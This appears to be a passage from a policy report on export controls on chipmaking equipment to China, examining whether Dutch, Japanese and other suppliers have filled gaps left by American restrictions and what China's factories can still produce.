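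The incentive to defend the Chinese market will therefore probably weaken first among makers of etching and deposition tools, whose Chinese competitors are advancing fastest. ASML can expect to keep its Chinese customers for longer. Fouquet says the factories now under construction in China will support demand in 2027 and beyond, and ASML openly opposes the MATCH Act. This complicates technology denial, because the seller with the most future business to protect in China makes the machines that China finds hardest to replace.

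## Have allied toolmakers filled the gap, and what has China gained?

ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to China after the United States restricted its own toolmakers. American toolmakers' sales to China also grew over the same years, so the allied firms' growth doesn't by itself show that they took business from American firms. Whether the controls have failed depends on whether Chinese factories can now make the advanced chips that Washington wants to deny them, not on how much equipment China buys.

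### From American rules to allied ones

For years Washington tried to keep China's chip industry behind without cutting it off. According to CSIS, a 2002 policy review described the aim as reserving advanced chipmaking tools for trusted partners while letting China buy older ones. The tools China could buy improved as the most advanced ones did.

The controls tightened from July 2019, when Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, but it applied a presumption of denial only to tools uniquely required to make chips of 10 nm and below. Between 2021 and 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The department approved 110 and denied 22, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which thinks the approved tools were very likely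 not advanced.

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, imposed much broader controls on China as a whole. The Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly agreed in January 2023 to join informally, and both issued rules that year. The Dutch rules stopped ASML from selling its three best immersion models to China, but only in late 2023. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says the Netherlands did not extend its licensing to further immersion machines until September 2024. Chinese factories therefore had almost two years after the American controls to buy machines they expected to lose access to.

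In December 2024 the United States added more Chinese factories to its Entity List, including SwaySure, PST and SiEn. It also restricted software that adapts older DUV machines for advanced chips, and extended its rules to many foreign-made tools, but exempted Dutch and Japanese ones. US and allied rules still differ, mainly on particular customers and repairs.

| What the toolmaker wants to do in China | American toolmaker | Dutch or Japanese toolmaker |
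|---|---|---|
| Sell a tool that only advanced production requires | needs an American licence | needs its own government's licence |
| Sell a node-agnostic tool to a factory on the Entity List | needs an American licence | usually free to sell, though its government restricts some tools by customer |
| Sell a node-agnostic tool to an unlisted factory making older chips | free to sell | free to sell |
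| Repair tools at a factory making advanced chips | needs an American licence | no equally broad restriction, though American parts may need an American licence |

Repairs matter because immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own engineers often do it on site. Toolmakers also help customers plan factories and train staff. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 some toolmakers also developed advanced production processes with Chinese clients.

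ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries, with SwaySure and SiEn also named as users. The Commerce Department had approved none of these applications when the Select Committee reviewed them, but ASML could still supply most of what it ships from the Netherlands without an American licence.

### Why a ban can create new competitors

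Tokyo Electron already competes with Lam and Applied Materials in several markets, and ASML competes with KLA in measurement tools. In other markets, a foreign company may have stayed out because its American rival was too far ahead, and an American ban can give it a reason to enter.

Suppose Chinese factories spend $400 million a year on one type of deposition tool, and an American company supplies nearly all of it. A Japanese company would have to spend $150 million to develop a competing tool and get it approved. It would win perhaps 10% of sales against the American company at a 25% profit margin, earning $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. That is less than its investment, so it stays out. If a ban removes the American company, the Japanese company might win 60% of sales at a 40% margin, earning $96 million a year, or $480 million over five years, which gives it good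 reason to enter.

A newcomer has reason to enter the market only if it expects the ban to last. If Washington lifted the ban after a year, the Japanese company would earn $96 million in that year and $40 million over the next four, which would not cover its costs. The newcomer's gain also depends on how many customers the ban covers. American companies can still sell node-agnostic tools to unlisted Chinese factories, so a foreign rival gains only part of the market.

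Once the new tool exists, its maker can also sell it in Taiwan or the United States. The American company may therefore lose business in countries the ban never covered, and lifting the ban would not remove its new competitor.

There is little direct evidence that allied toolmakers have filled the gap. ASML's measurement and inspection sales grew by almost 30% in 2025, its chief executive said in a results video, but he credited customers' general need for these tools and did not say how much China bought. Tokyo Electron's share of the etching market fell in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith's summary of its results. One would expect that share to rise if the company were taking over Lam's business, though a share can also fall because factories are being built where a rival is stronger.

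### Sales to restricted companies

The strongest evidence for backfilling comes from the toolmakers' private sales records, which the Select Committee obtained for its 2025 investigation. The committee looked at sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on at least one of three American lists: a Treasury list that limits investment, a Pentagon list of companies tied to China's military, and the Entity List. Only the Entity List imposes a licence requirement on exports, so an American firm would not necessarily have needed permission to sell to a restricted company. The committee favours much tighter controls but did not allege that any toolmaker had broken the law.

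Its fourth finding is that allied toolmakers' sales to restricted companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while American toolmakers' sales fell by 56%. Combined with the dollar figures for 2024, those changes give rough values for 2022:

| Sales to companies restricted at the time | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | about $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

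ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 figure and Tokyo Electron for $1.23 billion. The two companies gained at least $2.8 billion in sales while the Americans lost about $1 billion, so most of the gain cannot have come from replacing existing American sales.

Overall growth in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's China revenue explains about half of the increase in their sales to restricted companies. Those companies' share of that revenue grew by half. If sales to them tripled, the two firms' total China revenue must have doubled, so sales to restricted companies would have doubled even if their share had stayed the same.

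The lists also grew, with YMTC joining the Entity List in December 2022. A toolmaker that sold YMTC $300 million of equipment every year would have recorded no sales to a restricted company before the listing and $300 million a year afterwards. The committee's figures don't show how much of the increase arose this way.

Comparing sales to a fixed set of customers avoids this problem. In 2024, two of the American toolmakers made 20% of their worldwide revenue from companies that were on the lists by February 2025. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the figure was 19%. But only 2% of the American firms' revenue came from companies that were already restricted when they bought, compared with 9% for the allied firms. The American firms mostly stopped selling to companies once Washington listed them, but sold a great deal to companies that it listed later.

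Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that were added later rose by more than $2 billion. The Select Committee suspects that the companies added later took over the role of those already listed. If so, an American company filled part of the gap left by American controls, and could do so lawfully because the buyers had changed.

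### ASML's DUV sales

The committee's sixth finding concerns lithography, which no American toolmaker makes. China's share of the machines ASML sold rose steeply:

| China's share of ASML's sales, by number of machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024, about 90 of them to China. The American Enterprise Institute values the machines sold to China at $5–7 billion. China bought about 70% of the immersion machines but accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue, because it cannot buy the company's most expensive machines, the EUV models.

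These sales were lawful and they weaken the American policy, but they are not backfilling in the ordinary sense, because ASML did not replace an American supplier. Some of the sales instead replaced its own sales of newer machines. Chinese orders for two of its best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, fell to zero after the Dutch restricted them, while orders for the older NXT:1980i rose sharply. The Select Committee says all three models can make 7 nm chips, so the Dutch rule changed which machine China bought but did not stop it from buying machines that can make those chips.

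### Was it backfilling?

Three other factors could explain the allied firms' growth. Chinese factories may have been stockpiling tools from every supplier before new controls took effect. They may have needed more of the kinds of tools that allied firms make. Or the whole market may have grown, in which case American firms should have grown too.

According to CSIS's figures, American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. This suggests that allied firms did not broadly replace them, which should have stalled their sales there.

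American customs data understate American companies' sales of chip tools to China because they leave out tools shipped from other countries. In 2016 the three American companies' sales of these tools to China were about 1.1 times the value of all such exports from the United States to China. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, so at least two-thirds of the companies' sales must have shipped from other countries. KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that new controls might affect tools made in California, as opposed to those from its factories in Israel and Singapore. Later rules closed much of this gap in the controls, but someone comparing American and Japanese exports would still mistake some of the sales shipped from other countries for lost American business.

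The product mix explains much of ASML's growth. After 2022 China shifted its spending from advanced tools to tools for making older chips, which factories elsewhere were buying less often. Demand outside China for ASML's older types of machine was still weak in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. Weak demand elsewhere raises China's share of sales even if China buys no more than before.

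The December 2024 listings offer a small test of backfilling. American firms now needed licences to supply SwaySure, PST and SiEn, all important customers, while Tokyo Electron could in most cases keep selling to them without US approval. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue still fell from 42.7% in the last quarter of 2024 to 34.3% in the next, although backfilling should have made its sales there jump. In AllMind's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company said it had shipped some orders early and that investment by newer Chinese customers had peaked.

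The Select Committee's data for the first months of 2025 also suggest that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted companies than in 2024, though more than in 2022. The committee couldn't tell whether the firms had permanently reduced sales or only postponed deliveries. Either way, the allied firms did not move immediately to fill the gap, which fits stockpiling better than backfilling.

Tokyo Electron's later results show no surge in sales to China either. In the year to March 2026, China provided 34.1% of the company's record revenue of ¥2.44 trillion, or about ¥830 billion, according to Envalith. The company's finance chief was already looking to tools for advanced chips to make up for falling Chinese orders, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

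ASML's figures are harder to read because reports confuse total sales with machine sales. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of total sales in 2025 at 33%, which would be about €10.8 billion. But ASML's quarterly regional breakdown covers only machines, and 33% of its machine sales would be €8.1 billion, not counting servicing.

In October 2025 ASML (2025) warned that its China sales would "decline significantly" the following year. The German technology site heise described this as an expected collapse in the headline of *Lithography systems*. In January 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, put China at about 20% of that year's revenue, which then meant roughly €7 billion. In July 2026 ASML (2026) raised its forecast for total sales to €43–45 billion, and Zhang reported that in October the company still expected about 20%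 to come from China. On those figures, China will spend nearly €9 billion with ASML in 2026. That spending has fallen by at most a fifth, even though China's share of ASML's business has dropped sharply.

Separating the explanations properly would require sales figures for each type of tool and customer. Suppose Tokyo Electron's sales of etching tools rise by 80% in a year to newly listed factories and by 50% to similar unlisted ones. General demand and stockpiling should affect both groups, so they don't explain why sales to the listed factories are a fifth higher than they would have been with 50% growth (1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2).

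Listed factories may be expanding faster than others. ASML's lithography sales can be used to check this, since ASML has no American rival to replace. Faster expansion would explain the whole difference if ASML's sales to listed factories also outgrew its sales to unlisted ones by a fifth, but backfilling would be the more likely cause if its sales to both groups grew equally.

Ties between buyers could still distort the test. The memory maker CXMT is restricted and bought from four of the five leading toolmakers. CXJD, which has the same owner, is unrestricted and bought from all five. If CXJD passes tools to CXMT or makes chips on its behalf, sales that look unrelated to a restricted company may supply one.

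The published figures don't break down sales by both tool type and customer in this way, but they do set rough limits on how large backfilling could be. American sales to restricted companies were about $1 billion lower in 2024 than in 2022, and about $2.2 billion lower than if they had grown in line with China's total purchases. Even if allied firms had filled all of that larger gap, it would be around 6% of the $38 billion China spent with the five toolmakers in 2024. A small amount of the right equipment can matter a lot to a factory, but the claim that allied firms broadly took over the American market has little support.

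### What Golub's finding predicts

Golub found that after the Cold War, America's allies exported more to countries under US sanctions than otherwise similar non-allies did. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make chip tools and have defence pacts with the United States, so his result suggests that they will sell more to China as American firms withdraw.

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend far more on trade with China than the countries behind that result did on trade with their targets. China accounts for roughly a fifth of Japan's and South Korea's goods trade and less than a tenth of the Netherlands'. Golub's main estimate is for a country that does 1% of its trade with the target, and few countries in his data did more than 10%.

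Early's older estimate for US sanctions shows why extrapolating such results is risky. In that estimate, an ally with no dependence trades $54 million a year less with the target than a similar country without a pact, and each percentage point of dependence adds $125 million. At 1%, the ally trades about $70 million more. A straight-line extrapolation to 20% gives about $2.4 billion more (20 × $125 million − $54 million). Almost none of the data lie near 20%, so nobody knows whether trade keeps rising at that rate, levels off, or falls because the sender presses its most important allies harder.

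Golub's comparison also relies on suppliers that are not American allies. Most goods have many such suppliers, but nearly all the leading foreign makers of chip tools are in allied countries. If their exports rise, researchers have no comparable group of non-allied toolmakers to help them judge whether the alliance contributed to the increase.

National dependence on China has also been a poor predictor of which governments object. The Netherlands is the least dependent of the three, yet it openly opposes the MATCH Act. One Dutch company's large business in China probably explains this better than the country's total trade does. South Korea depends on China far more but is less free to act on its interests, because the US rule for foreign-made tools does not exempt Korean ones.

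The finding is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that allies will limit their sales. It cannot be used to predict how much more they will sell. So far, the Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted some sales, even as their companies' total sales grew.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC was making and selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. It printed each dense layer in several exposures on immersion machines, a technique called multi-patterning. The factory prints part of the pattern, processes the wafer, lines it up again and prints the next part between the existing lines. Each round takes time and can introduce errors, especially if the new pattern is slightly misaligned.

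A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Most need only one exposure, but about a dozen layers need two to four. An immersion machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, so a layer that takes three exposures runs at about 92 wafers an hour. ASML's latest standard EUV machine can pattern such a layer in a single exposure, at 220 wafers an hour. Overall, the institute estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as Taiwan's TSMC does with EUV.

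Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, suffers more. SMIC has been developing a 5 nm process that the institute says costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the cost figure refers to a whole wafer, the cost gap per working chip is far larger. Suppose each company's wafer holds 80 chips. If TSMC pays $10,000 for a wafer and 64 chips work, each working chip costs about $156. If SMIC pays $14,500 and 16 work, each costs about $906, nearly six times as much.

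Huawei, SMIC's main customer for these chips, can bear such costs because it has few other suppliers and the Chinese state wants the chips made. A high price alone is therefore unlikely to stop production. Low yields limit production more, because each failed chip uses up time on machines that SMIC can't easily replace.

Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the machines run around the clock, and many of them went to factories that make memory or older chips. Reaching it would also require enough equipment for the other manufacturing steps.

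A small part of that capacity would still be enough for Huawei's plans. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in an AI chip. If 80 dies fit on a wafer and only 20% work, Huawei needs 100,000 wafers. At 120 exposures each, that is 12 million exposures a year, or the full output of five machines. If the machines ran at half their maximum speed, Huawei would need ten, and China already has an estimated 270 ASML machines capable of 7 nm production.

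So the number of immersion machines is probably not what limits Huawei today. Whether China can buy another 50 would make little difference to its AI-chip output in the short run. More machines would matter if SMIC wanted to make 5 nm chips in large numbers, or to make advanced phone and AI chips at the same time. The machines China already owns would lose much of their value if ASML stopped maintaining them.

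### How many AI chips Huawei gets

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|
| US government: Ascend AI chips made in China | 2025 | 200,000 at most |
| Press reports: equivalent of Ascend 910C chips | 2025 | 250,000 |
| Outside analysis: 910C chips, including those made from stockpiled parts | 2025 | 800,000 |
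| Same analysis: 910C chips, if memory remains scarce | 2026 | about 300,000 |
| Huawei's target: logic dies | 2026 | 1.6 million |

The Select Committee cites the first four figures. The American Enterprise Institute also reports shipments of 800,000 for 2025, but says most of them used wafers that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. The high figure therefore measures what Huawei could sell, including products whose wafers did not come from Chinese factories. The lowest figure is a better guide for judging the controls on chip tools because it measures what China could make.

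The target for 2026 is harder to assess. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, several times what the US government thought China was making in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres say China's machines will "almost certainly" be able to print that many dies, and they are probably right. But an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. If memory remains scarce, Huawei could have over a million finished dies and still deliver only 300,000 chips.

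American firms were on course to make and install more than 14 million AI chips at home in 2025, according to the Select Committee. Huawei's 200,000 would be about 1.4% of that, and even 800,000 would be less than 6%. The gap in computing power was wider because many of the American chips were Nvidia's Blackwell models, which have two to four times the performance of Huawei's 910C. The institute puts China's production at 1–2% of the American-led chip industry's capacity.

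The controls have therefore kept China's output of advanced chips small but have not stopped it. The Select Committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only a little since 2020. Allied immersion machines and American tools both made that growth possible, since the factories in Huawei's network have used both. The sales records are not enough to determine how much less SMIC would have made if the Netherlands had restricted every immersion machine in October 2022.

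### What the lack of EUV still prevents

Without EUV, China can make near-frontier chips but struggles to make them cheaply and in volume. This gets harder with each generation, because a 7 nm chip needs extra exposures on about a dozen layers, while a 5 nm or 3 nm chip needs them on more layers and with less room for error. The Select Committee says ASML's best immersion models can work at 5 nm and sometimes 3 nm, but probably with lower yields, and China can no longer buy those models.

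China could double its 7 nm output and still fall further behind, because chipmakers with EUV are moving to more advanced processes. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in January 2026 that customers were shifting AI chips from 4 nm to 3 nm and increasing production at 2 nm. ASML expects to be able to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027.

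Leading memory makers are also using EUV for more layers of their newest chips, according to ASML. CXMT has to develop high-bandwidth memory without it. If memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, the EUV ban may restrict Chinese AI chip production as much through its effect on CXMT as through its effect on SMIC.

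## Could suppliers in other countries replace American, Dutch and Japanese tools?

If the Netherlands and Japan matched every American control, Chinese factories would have to look for foreign tools elsewhere, and few companies elsewhere make them. CSET's figures for 2024 leave little of the market for anyone outside the leading countries:

| Type of tool | Shares of world sales, 2024 | Left for all other countries |
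|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | about 1% |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | about 6% |
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | at most 4%, including China |

Dry etching tools were an $18.5 billion market that year, so 1% is about $185 million. China buys roughly two-fifths of the world's chipmaking equipment. If that holds for etching, it spent about $7.4 billion on these tools. Even if every small etching toolmaker sold only to China, together they would meet 2.5% of that demand. They could expand, but from a very low base.

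### South Korean toolmakers

South Korea makes the widest range of tools outside the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. *CXMT, IPO로 최대 14조원 확보* (황, 2026) lists several South Korean companies that sell to China. Jusung Engineering makes atomic layer deposition tools, which Chinese toolmakers hardly sell yet. Wonik IPS makes other deposition tools, PSK makes stripping and cleaning tools, and Zeus makes cleaning tools. Nextin's machines detect tiny defects, and Auros Technology's check that each layer lines up with the one below. No South Korean company makes a substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

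Nextin and Auros may matter more than their size suggests, because they compete with KLA in measurement tools. 황 writes that Korean firms might also replace American and Japanese suppliers of some other restricted tools. But Lee Jong-hwan, a chip engineering professor whom 황 quotes, sees opportunities for them mainly in older, less demanding processes. If he is right, most Korean tools would go to factories that Washington is not trying to cut off.

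Recent sales don't suggest that Korean toolmakers are filling a gap. 凤凰网's *长鑫存储不再买单！韩系半导体设备商在华营收暴跌超40%* (2026) gives the China revenue of Jusung and PSK from their regulatory filings, along with China's share of each company's total. Together these imply how much each sold elsewhere:

| Revenue, billions of won | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jusung, China | 346 | 200 |
| Jusung, elsewhere | about 63 | about 111 |
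| PSK, China | 172 | 92 |
| PSK, elsewhere | about 227 | about 366 |

China's total equipment purchases barely changed in 2025, so the two Korean companies lost market share there. 凤凰网 attributes this to a change in the pace of CXMT's investment and to competition from Chinese toolmakers, which now supply half of China's stripping tools. Even in 2024, the Korean companies' combined sales in China were only about $380 million, or 1% of what Chinese factories spent with the five leading toolmakers.

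Orders could recover, since CXMT raised about $8 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, partly to expand its production lines. But China's share of Jusung's revenue had dropped further, to 31%, in the first half of the year.

South Korea also has more to lose from a dispute with Washington than its toolmakers' sales. Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big chipmakers, own factories in China that need American equipment. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports that Washington replaced their standing permission to import this equipment with an annual licence for 2026. A Korean government that defended a toolmaker's sales to China would have to consider whether Washington would renew the licence. AMRO (2026), which monitors East Asian economies, finds that American and allied controls increasingly shape where Korean firms can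 invest and upgrade.

Samsung and SK Hynix are reportedly replacing some Chinese tools with Korean, American and other ones to prepare for stricter rules (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*). A month later, TechNode's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly evaluate Chinese AMEC tools for China fabs* (2026) reported that they were considering Chinese etching tools for their factories in China. Both reports make sense if the companies want their factories in China to be able to run without American tools and their factories elsewhere to avoid Chinese ones. Korean toolmakers would then win orders at home, which would give them less reason to risk American penalties by selling to China.

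### Allies, partners and non-aligned states

South Korea and Germany have defence treaties with the United States but are not part of the informal arrangement it reached with the Netherlands and Japan in 2023. Taiwan and Israel rely on American weapons but have no such treaty. Singapore and Malaysia avoid taking sides between the great powers, though Singapore works closely with the American military.

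| Source | What it could supply | Ties to Washington and Beijing | US licence needed to sell tools to certain listed Chinese factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | deposition, cleaning and some measurement tools, used tools | US ally, with about a fifth of its goods trade with China | for a short list of tools |
| Germany | optics, lasers and other components | US ally that opposes the MATCH Act | usually none |
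| Taiwan | components, used tools | relies on US arms, and China claims it | for most tools |
| Israel | measurement tools, some from American-owned plants | relies on US arms | for most tools |
| Singapore and Malaysia | tools from American-owned plants, goods passing through their ports | non-aligned, trade heavily with both | for most tools |

The last column comes from the American rules of December 2024. They exempt the 33 countries that belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal authority to control the most important tools, according to *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), a slide presentation by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Germany is on the list, but South Korea, also an American ally, is not.

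BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires companies in the other countries to get a licence before selling the most advanced tools to anyone in China, unless their own government has equivalent controls. A further rule covers sales to certain factories and companies on the Entity List, initially 16. South Korea is in a middle group of countries whose companies need a licence for only a short list of tools, again unless their government already controls them. Companies from Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia need a licence for most types of chipmaking tool.

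A Korean company can still lawfully sell many node-agnostic tools in China. Taiwanese companies face stricter rules at home, because Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in 2025.

### German components

Germany contributes to lithography mainly by supplying components for ASML's machines. Zeiss makes the optics, and Trumpf makes the lasers that power the light source in EUV machines. A chip factory can't use these components on their own, so neither company could replace ASML as a supplier to SMIC. But a Chinese company developing its own lithography machine could use them.

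A foreign component helps a Chinese company most when it replaces the part that the company would take longest to make. Suppose the company needs two years to develop the moving stage that holds the wafer, three years to develop a laser and eight to develop a lens. Working on all three at once, it would have a machine in eight years. If it could buy the lens abroad, it would have the machine in three years. Buying only the stage would save no time.

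American rules restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers only if the parts are subject to US export law. A German company could lawfully sell them a component with too little American content or technology to fall under that law, unless German or European Union rules restricted the sale. Zeiss has a commercial reason to avoid such sales, since ASML is a major customer and owns almost a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business. European makers of pumps, valves and sensors may have no similar tie to a single toolmaker.

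The German government objects to Washington making these decisions for it. In late November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Zeiss warned that the American measures would burden European companies disproportionately. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe's controls were effective, with no leakage. He may be right that few goods get past those controls, but a lack of leakage doesn't show whether companies are exporting parts that the controls don't cover.

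### American factories abroad

Singapore, Malaysia and Israel matter to the tool trade largely because American companies make tools there. KLA and Applied Materials have committed to major expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia. KLA also has a factory in Israel. Israel has measurement companies of its own, including Nova and Camtek.

These factories help explain why the three American companies' tool sales to China rose from 1.1 times American tool exports to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024. Most of the rise came after 2020, when the ratio was 1.5. CSIS estimated the sales by subtracting servicing and unrelated products, such as machines for making displays, from the revenue that the companies reported from China. Some of the 2024 data are estimates.

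The ratio shows that most of these tools ship from other countries. It doesn't show whether American factories lost any work, as this example of a company whose machines all cost the same makes clear:

| Machines sold to China in a year | Shipped from California | Shipped from Singapore | Total ÷ shipped from California |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| If the company moves production abroad | 50 | 105 | 3.1 |
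| If it only adds production abroad | 100 | 210 | 3.1 |

The ratio also can't show how many of the tools were made abroad. If a company builds a machine in California, stores it in Singapore and later sells it to China, American customs records an export to Singapore.

It also doesn't show how much of the change was due to export controls. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the change began as a lawful way to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. The sharpest increase came as the rules tightened, which supports their account. But companies also build factories in Southeast Asia to lower their costs and be near customers, and many of the tools they sold needed no licence from any country. Chinese customers have recently started requiring toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to remove American citizens from their supply chains.

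Moving shipments abroad is much less useful now that American controls also cover American-owned factories in other countries. Under the December 2024 rules, an American-owned factory in Malaysia needs a licence to sell most types of tool to the designated Chinese companies, while a Japanese-owned factory there needs one only for tools on the short list. The Malaysian government could decline to help enforce these rules, but it couldn't order Lam to break them, and Malaysia has no toolmaker of its own that could take Lam's place.

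The factories may still help China indirectly. Local firms that learn to make parts for Lam or Applied Materials could sell similar parts to Chinese toolmakers, and engineers could move to Chinese firms.

### Used machines

A used Lam etching tool can replace a new one more easily than a rival's product can, because the factory's engineers already know how to run it. Chinese chipmakers have long bought used machines to make up for restrictions on new ones, according to 张. By August 2026, waiting times for new tools had passed a year, which made used ones even more attractive. If a new machine takes fourteen months to arrive and a used one can be running in four, the used one gives the factory ten extra months of production.

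The supply of used tools is shrinking. Samsung and SK Hynix now keep many machines they would once have sold and use them to make older chips or to package finished ones. New factories in India and Vietnam are also looking for used tools. China can't solve this by paying more, because a higher price may get a factory to sell an old machine but doesn't increase the number of old machines that exist.

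American-made tools also remain subject to US export law after resale. BIS tells companies to investigate before servicing a machine if they aren't sure it was exported with the right licences. The buyer of a diverted machine may therefore have to keep it running without its maker's help. The buyer can strip other used machines for parts, but that leaves fewer machines to run.

### Why AI chips are easier to divert

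Smugglers have had more success with AI chips than with the machines that make them. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, and the indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through the same two countries, with false documents about who would use them. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and notes that investigators worked out the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

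These are allegations, but the method they describe suits servers. A server works wherever there is power and cooling, and the buyer doesn't need Nvidia to install it. Many companies have a plausible reason to order servers, so a false buyer does not stand out.

A middleman who orders an etching tool is much easier to notice. Toolmakers normally adapt each machine to a particular factory and send engineers to install it, so they expect to know where it is going. When the supplier would usually do this work, BIS treats an order from a distributor with no factory as a warning sign.

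Size and complexity also make each seizure more damaging to the smuggler. Suppose customs officers stop one crate in ten. A smuggler who sends 20 crates of servers can expect 18 to arrive, and the servers in them will work. But a machine that is split across 20 crates and needs the parts in all of them has only about a 12% chance of arriving complete (0.9^20).

Toshiba Machine shipped machines to the Soviet Union under false papers and, as their maker, could send engineers to install them. A trading company in Singapore can also falsify papers, but it can't install the machine. Diverting a complete tool therefore usually requires either the maker's cooperation or a used machine that the buyer can install without the maker's help.

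Spare parts are more like chips. Many fit in a small box, one buyer's order looks much like another's, and a factory's own technicians can install some of them.

### When willingness isn't enough

Early's theory would suggest that South Korea is a likely sanctions buster, because it is a large trading economy close to China, already does a great deal of business there and has an alliance with Washington that might protect its firms. Yet the Korean toolmakers Jusung and PSK sold much less to China in 2025 than in 2024. One year of sales by two companies is weak evidence against the theory, especially since CXMT was changing its plans. Even much higher Korean sales would not have given China a substitute for immersion lithography.

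A country's political support is of little use to China if it has no tools to sell. Russia has more reason than most countries to help China resist American controls, but it has to buy chipmaking tools abroad itself. For complete advanced machines, a country's ability to make them is a better guide to whether it might supply China than its alliances or its trade with China.

The theory applies better to goods that many companies sell. Singapore and Malaysia have the busy ports and commercial ties that once made Dubai useful to Iran, and prosecutors say that AI chips have taken that route. Parts for chipmaking tools could travel the same way. Sales figures for complete tools would not include these parts, but the parts could keep China's existing machines running and help Chinese toolmakers finish their own.

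## What can a sender do to stop others filling the gap?

A sender can threaten to punish companies that supply the target, but the threat has to outweigh what they earn there. The invented toolmaker's yearly profit rose by $270 million when the sender's own companies left the market. If the sender has a 10% chance of catching and punishing it, the penalty must exceed $2.7 billion to outweigh that gain ($270 million ÷ 0.1). To make the toolmaker leave the market altogether, the penalty must exceed $3.5 billion, because the company would also lose the $80 million it earned there before the ban. If better detection raised the chance of punishment to 50%, a penalty above $540 million would outweigh the gain.

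Losing business can hurt a company more than a fine, as Toshiba Machine found. Suppose the invented toolmaker uses an American laser in every machine it builds and earns $1 billion a year outside the target. If Washington cut off the lasers and the company needed three years to replace them, it would lose $3 billion. Even a 10% chance of that loss would outweigh the $270 million gain. Washington also wouldn't need to win a court case, because it could refuse the next export licence.

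A threat to cripple a company is harder to believe when the sender needs that company too. Crippling ASML, for example, would also hurt the factories that make America's AI chips.

Larger fines cannot deter a lawful sale. When Tokyo Electron sells an etching tool to a listed Chinese factory and needs no American licence to do so, it faces no risk of punishment. Most of the chip-tool trade that worries Washington is lawful in this way, so the sender first has to change its own law or persuade an ally to change theirs.

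### What American enforcement has achieved

Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, asked how enforcement agencies with few resources can make sanctions more effective. They studied American trade with sanctioned states. American companies know that American law applies to them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a Dutch or Japanese company will do.

*The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson, 2024) examined trade between third countries and the targets of US sanctions from 2003 to 2015. Companies often avoid even lawful business with a sanctioned country to stay out of trouble, which is known as de-risking. Early and Peterson therefore expected trade to fall when Washington punished violators more often and more severely. It did, even when the punished company came from neither of the two trading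 countries. For example, if Washington fined a German bank, trade between Japan and Iran might shrink.

The declines were statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but they may have been small, and the penalties may not have caused them. Washington may punish violators hardest when it is also pressing other governments to cut their trade, and a correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

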